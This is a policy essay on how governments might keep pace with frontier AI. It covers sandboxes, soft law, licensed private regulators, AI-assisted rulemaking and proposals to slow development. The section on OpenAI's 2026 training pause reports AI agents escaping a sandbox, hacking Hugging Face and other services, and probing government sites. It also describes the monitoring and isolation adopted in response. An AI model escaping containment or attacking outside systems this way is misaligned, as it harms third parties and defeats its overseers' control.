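*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to use sandboxes for dangerous technologies, provided the sandboxes have a firm outer limit. In the paper's model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms while developing it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Development is irreversible, because people can't forget how to build something. The best policy for a regulator guarding against the worst case is a fixed fee to take part, no further charge for each step of research, and a hard limit on how far the research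 can go.

Within the limit, the developer is free to respond to what it learns. If it finds that the technology is too dangerous to be worth continuing, it stops, and the regulator would agree. The limit is there for the opposite case. Suppose the next step of research would bring society a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it isn't, and the developer would get the whole benefit but bear only 2 of the loss. If p is the probability that the technology is safe, the developer wants to continue when

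p > 2 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 67%. Society should continue only when p > 10 × (1 − p), or above about 91%. A developer that is 80% sure of safety will therefore go on when it should stop. If disasters are rare and sudden, each quiet month makes it a little more confident, and without a limit it may never stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the limit should change only as the regulator's own beliefs change. A developer's growing confidence isn't a good enough reason to extend it. The regulator therefore needs experts who can form an independent view, so a sandbox doesn't solve the shortage of technical staff in government. The model treats the regulator as a single body that wants what is best for society, and most regulators fall short of that.

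The EU's AI sandboxes are behind schedule. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one running by August 2026, but the deadline is now August 2027. The sandboxes will probably suit a start-up with a medical product better than a frontier developer. A hospital can try a diagnostic tool on a few hundred patients and learn most of what it needs to know, but a trial of that size can't show how a general-purpose model will behave with hundreds of millions of users.

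### Soft law's record

Soft law is the quickest of these designs because nobody has to enact it. Marchant thinks it is the best available answer to the pacing problem, though he calls it the worst form of governance "except for all the others". Writing in 2021, he recalled meetings 15 years earlier at which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no binding law specifically for nanotechnology when he wrote.

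The strongest evidence against relying on soft law alone is his own database, in which most AI programmes had no public way of enforcing their promises. In the Carnegie Council article, he concludes more narrowly that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and when somebody outside the programme can enforce it indirectly. Leading journals, for instance, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists have followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and a court may treat a well-established guideline as the measure of reasonable care.

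Frontier AI has fewer such enforcers. A company doesn't need a journal's approval to release a model, and Marchant acknowledges that guidelines work less well when following them cuts profits. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to what he recommends, because it is backed by a binding duty. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by the day the labelling rules took effect. By contrast, a company that breaks the White House accord of September 2026 mainly risks the government's displeasure, which depends on who is in government.

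Soft law can also lead to statutes, as it did when California made safety frameworks compulsory. But it risks replacing them, because a legislator who can point to a voluntary accord has an excuse to do nothing. Voters also have no say in what the companies promised.

### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose dividing the work of regulation between the government and private regulators that it licenses. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and require AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

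Private regulators would address two causes of delay. They could pay engineers far more than the civil service does, and they could change their methods without a consultation or a vote. The government would oversee a few regulators instead of every technical detail.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. American steamboat owners paid their own inspectors from 1838, with no measurable effect on explosions, and before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities. Hadfield and Clark answer that a government can revoke a regulator's licence, but the government would first have to notice that the regulator was too lenient.

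Europe already has something similar for medical devices, where governments authorise private bodies to certify products. One German body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

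Outcomes are also harder to set for AI than for implants. A government can count ruptured implants, but it can't measure a private regulator's success at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The proposal therefore suits frequent, countable harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, much better than the rare and irreversible harms that make speed important. For rare harms, a regulator's licence would in practice depend on whether it follows good procedures, and the government would need its own experts to judge that.

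### Officials who use AI

All these designs still require people to read, draft and check a great deal of text. AI is good at this work, and several governments have begun using it to help make rules.

The most useful figures come from Britain, where officials built a tool called Consult that finds the main themes in responses to a public consultation and sorts each response under them. The Scottish government first used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and its staff checked and refined the themes. Later that year, the British government reported that Consult had sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts had then spent 22 hours checking the results. If a person needed three minutes to read and sort each response, the same job would take 2,500 hours, or well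 over a year of full-time work. The government projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year.

American agencies have gone further, with less evidence that the results are good. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a team set up to cut government spending had built a tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal. At the housing department, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, though an employee said it had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and hoped to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough," though its rules cover matters such as aircraft safety.

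The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that will use AI to track the effects of laws, compare them with court rulings and public services, and suggest amendments. The government forecasts that this will speed up law-making by 70%. But the country has no elected legislature with the power to block a law, so other governments wouldn't learn much from the result about how fast they could change their own laws.

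AI can also make analysis look more objective than it is. Carvão and colleagues report that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills. The scores vary with the prompt's wording and the model used, and the value judgements behind them are rarely visible. Two legislative aides from different parties could ask different models about the same bill, and each could get an apparently neutral analysis that supports their party's position.

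### Better decisions or better excuses?

In his essay *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo defines bureaucracy as society's way of "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and argues that AI could improve all four. It could also make agencies easier to scrutinise, because outsiders could trace how an agency got from the evidence to its decision.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel replies that Caputo describes what agencies can do but leaves out what they want. He argues that officials often settle the important questions before the public process begins. If so, an agency with better AI will produce longer and more convincing justifications for decisions it has already made.

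Broughel's best argument is that AI could make public comments on proposed rules less informative. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so a good one suggested that its author had a stake in the rule and something useful to say. AI lets people produce such comments with almost no effort or expense. Agencies may then discount all of them, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write. He compares this to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices, so owners of good cars stop selling. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

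But Broughel also cites a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 federal offices that write rules, almost all of which said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A tool that finds the one useful objection among 50,000 responses could therefore improve a rule, at least where officials are willing to listen. Agencies could also keep comments useful by checking who sent them, though this would discourage some people who have good reason to stay anonymous.

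In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He adds that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to check whether an agency's stated reasons match its evidence. This would make a bad justification riskier for the agency, particularly in court, where a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment. It would have less effect on Congress, because no court can order it to pass a law.

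Broughel seems right about agencies under pressure to reach a particular answer, and Caputo about those that are overwhelmed. A labour inspectorate with a ten-year backlog would gain a lot from AI even if nobody's incentives changed. A department that wants to repeal half its regulations will do so faster with AI, whether or not the repeals are justified.

### Which steps could AI shorten?

| Step | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
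| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a problem | Monitor incident reports, test new models | Getting companies to disclose what they know |
| Drafting | Write and translate text, find conflicts with other laws | Deciding what the rule should achieve |
| Consultation | Sort and summarise responses | Letting people read the proposal and discuss it |
| Passing a law | Estimate the effects of each amendment | Bargaining and winning votes |
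| Court review | Search the record, prepare arguments | Hearings, judges' deliberation and appeals |
| Enforcement | Pick out suspicious cases | Hearing the company's defence |

The gain depends on how much of the total time goes on work that AI can do. If that share is f, and AI makes the work s times faster, a process that used to take T months will take

T × (1 − f + f/s)

If a third of the AI Act's 39 months went on such work, AI that did it ten times faster would have cut the total to about 27 months, and AI that did it instantly would have cut it to 26. At a doubling every four months, the time horizon of AI agents would still grow about 90-fold during those 26 months of negotiation.

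AI could save agencies less time in practice, because opponents of a rule have it too. A company can use it to file longer comments and bring more lawsuits, which gives the agency more to answer. Mistakes would also cause delays. If an AI-drafted rule relies on a study that doesn't exist, a court may send it back to the agency, which will have to start the consultation again.

Some writers hope AI could also shorten the bargaining. Séb Krier has suggested that everyone could have a personal AI agent to negotiate for them, so that billions of private deals might replace many general rules. Caputo and Broughel both reject this as unrealistic. It would also be a strange way to handle dangerous models, since a developer can't reach an agreement with everyone a cyberattack might harm. AI might still help legislators find a compromise they had overlooked, but a senator who accepts it has to defend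 it to voters and donors. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks stalled because the parties disagreed about what the law should do, and a faster drafting tool would not have changed that.

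## Should AI development be slowed so that governments can catch up?

Some people would rather slow AI down than speed government up, and measured by time horizons, the two help equally. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow about 30-fold in the 39 months the EU spent on its AI Act, instead of almost 900-fold. Growth would also be about 30-fold if horizons kept doubling every four months but the EU finished in half the time.

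### What would each proposal slow?

| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would decide | What would end the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
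| Draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Dangerous advances in AI | Governments that join | A way to go on without catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Release of advanced models | A regulator in the US Commerce Department | Approval of each model |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | Growth in capabilities | The US government | Presumably a decision by the same government |
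| California's SB 27, 2026 | AI research at the largest developers | The state of California | A set waiting period for each new model, and presumably a change in the rules for the rest |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading lab stopped training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling models that can. This argument is fair for safety research but weaker for governments, since the EU was rewriting its draft act to cover ChatGPT that spring and could have used a six-month pause.

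The 2025 statement came from the same institute, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. It is one sentence long and doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes some of the mechanisms and would let people keep using today's safe applications. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have an international body authorise AI development. Governments would assume that anyone who exceeded the treaty's limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to prove what a secretive lab intended.

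Licensing is the more familiar approach. CSIS notes that OpenAI favoured licences for powerful models in 2023. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have started with federal testing. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, Congress would have received a detailed plan for oversight within 360 days, with licensing among the options. A licence can apply before training or before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company could presumably keep using an unapproved model to speed up its own research.

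The SAFE AI Act draft deals with speed more directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors did not advertise this at first; their November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers over dangerous models, but not speed.

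Limiting the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure it, and the available measures are poor. Suppose a rule allowed time horizons to double no more than once a year. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned more than three and a half doublings, so the uncertainty about that one model would exceed three years of permitted progress. A company accused of breaking the rule could easily use that uncertainty in its defense.

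Other proposals limit the inputs to AI research, which are easier to count. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes the two main versions. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go toward making models more capable. A deployment lag requires the company to do AI research with models that are some months old. The cap has an immediate effect, while the lag matters more later, when AI does most of the research. elifland and romeo would use both.

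Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California on 8 December 2026 to slow AI development. SB 27 would apply a cap and a lag to the largest developers from April 2027, although the percentage for the cap and the number of months for the lag are still blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might gain a year, "quite optimistically". They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their considerable doubts about it carry more weight than their enthusiasm.

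### Did OpenAI pause training in 2026?

OpenAI has paused part of its AI training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "paused frontier training efforts" after a model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers test AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. The statement does not mention a pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

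OpenAI had good reason to pause training. In July its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Then on 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. It moved risky work into better-isolated systems and extended its automatic monitoring. It now expects staff to stop an activity if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives some idea of the resources a developer needs for caution even when training isn't paused.

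Nobody outside OpenAI could check when it was safe to resume training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says some readers suspect that a lab could use a safety pause to explain away a training run that had gone badly. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but an outsider would struggle to detect it. Liu also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

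KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a second pause within three months, and the Otago Daily Times published *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) in late September. The August headlines were broader than what OpenAI had done, so "pauses training" is not good evidence that OpenAI halted everything.

Rivals did not join in. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He wrote that limiting speed would require coordination between companies, some of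 it legally difficult without government help. Antitrust law is the obvious difficulty, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products closely resembles cartel behavior.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits that would stop AI from completely taking over its own development, but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The White House accord with the companies sets no such limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

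### Would governments use the time?

The case for slowing AI on governments' behalf has four premises:

1. Governments lack time.
2. A slowdown would give them more of it.
3. They would use it.
4. The cost is acceptable.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, defends the first of these with a comparison to a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison fits the EU's standards committees, which are working on something definite and haven't finished, better than it fits Congress. By December 2026, more than three and a half years after the open letter called for a pause of at least six months, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. Its leaders lacked the will to act as much as the time. A slowdown might even make them less willing, because it would reduce the alarm that led to the bills of 2026.

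Governments could make a slowdown less likely to be wasted by ending restrictions when companies meet a condition, such as passing an outside audit, rather than on a fixed date. Companies can simply wait for a date to pass, but a condition gives the people who most want the restriction lifted a reason to do the work. The regulator might never agree that the condition has been met. A deadline for its decision would help, and deadlines do seem to have made OSHA faster.

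Some of the time would also be spent working out what a slowdown is. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, even though the idea has become popular in Washington and San Francisco. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask for a slower pace.

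### Could anyone enforce it?

The UN panel estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 15% is in China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover about 90% of it. By comparison, the campaign against leaded petrol had to reach 117 countries. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and they depend on chips from a few suppliers.

A regulator can know where AI chips are without knowing what they are used for. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research requires companies to report how they use their computing power and auditors to check those reports. This applies even to a rule that isn't about computing power, such as a deployment lag, because a company could break it using machines that nobody monitors.

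SB 27 shows how hard it is to write a slowdown into law. Lifland and his co-authors point out that independent checks would start in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that developers could choose how to count operations. The bill also exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Better methods let small new models outperform large old ones, so a developer could do its research with exempt models at little disadvantage.

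Another worry is that progress would jump when the limits ended. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. They would cap this share at 15% and move the freed computing power to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at great speed, by about a year, which they think is most likely too little. The company would still have its chips when the cap ended, so it could return to 64% overnight, more than quadrupling the computing power it uses to make models more capable.

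The company would probably not get further ahead than it would have without a cap, since it would have missed a year of experiments. But governments would face several steps of progress at once, which the slowdown was meant to prevent. A regulator could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually, provided it kept its authority until the end.

### Rivals and delayed cures

The United States leads China five to one in computing, according to the UN panel's figures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the lead at about nine to one and concludes that it is large enough for the country to slow down.

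At the more cautious ratio of five to one, whether the United States could cap research computing alone and stay ahead of China depends on the size of the cap. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, and developers in both countries spend 64% on research. American developers would then use 48 units for research and Chinese developers 9.6. If only the Americans adopted a 15% cap, they would have 11.25 units for research, still slightly more than China. With a 10% cap they would have 7.5, less than China. At nine to one, a 15% cap would leave them with about twice China's research computing.

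These totals treat each country as one laboratory. If five equal American companies shared the 48 units, each would have 9.6 even without a cap, as much as China would have if its government made its developers pool everything. Parrack discusses this objection, along with the possibility that export controls on chips will fail. So whether the United States can adopt a cap without falling behind China depends partly on whether American companies would be allowed to work together and whether Chinese companies would be made to.

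Lifland and colleagues reply, in their August proposals for the US frontier, that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models and could also steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it would no longer hold if they caught up. A developer with enough chips and good researchers can also find many of the same improvements without help.

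A slowdown may also protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, this conflict of interest is a good reason for a public body to set the pace, and for smaller developers to have a say in how it does so.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could lead to cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. To justify that on deaths alone, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by at least 0.6 percentage points.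 A reduction that large is easy to believe for someone who thinks the chance is one in ten, but impossible for someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand, or 0.01%.

Delay would probably do less harm than this, because a cap leaves existing models in use and frees computing power to run them, and a new drug would still need clinical trials. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a short delay also does relatively little harm when a technology is growing fast. But the loss of income could be large. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, losing a year of AI progress would reduce output by less than half a percent, but in their extreme one, where output grows by 15% a year, it could reduce output by more than a tenth. The extreme scenario is also the one in which governments would most need a slowdown.

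### Using the gap before everyone has the model

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a less drastic approach in 2025, which is to build defences before a new AI ability spreads. A new ability first appears in a few expensive models, then gets cheaper until almost anyone can have it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, since trying to stop the spread altogether would probably fail and would require intrusive controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that repair the damage. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government could restrict early access to a model, help hospitals install security updates and pay for backups.

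The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives an estimate of the buffer's length. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A lag of that length after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April would put a comparable hacking model on the internet in October or November, near the early end of Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months.

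These figures may understate the lag, because they compare public models, and developers have stronger ones that they haven't released. A developer that warned the authorities while a model was still in the laboratory would give them more time. The figures may also overstate the lag for a particular ability, since an open model that trails on average across many tests may already have caught up on one of them.

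| Defence | Time it took or would take | Within 3 months? | Within 7 months? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A software maker fixes a flaw it knows about | Days or weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic extends early access to more power, water and health organisations | 8 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| The EU amends its AI Act | 8 months | No | Almost |
| Scientists go from the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to a first authorised vaccine | 11 months | No | No |
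| California introduces SB 53 and brings it into force | 12 months | No | No |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures start, once Congress has passed it | 18 months | No | No |

The time needed to write a software fix doesn't include the time needed to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the update. Seven months would be enough to repair the most widely used software and perhaps to get the fixes into well-run organisations, but not into every hospital. It would be too short to pass most laws or develop a vaccine, so governments would have to prepare those before the ability appeared. An agency that already had emergency powers, or a factory already under contract to make vaccines, could still use a buffer of a few months.

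Slowing the leading developers doesn't necessarily lengthen this buffer, and it can shorten it. Suppose open-weight developers are three months behind and make progress independently. If only the leaders stop for two months, the new ability arrives two months later, but the world has only one month to prepare before anyone can download it. If the followers depend on copying the leaders, the new ability and its open-weight release are both delayed, and the buffer stays at three months. To lengthen it, governments would also have to delay the publication of weights, and the developer they would most need to persuade is in China.
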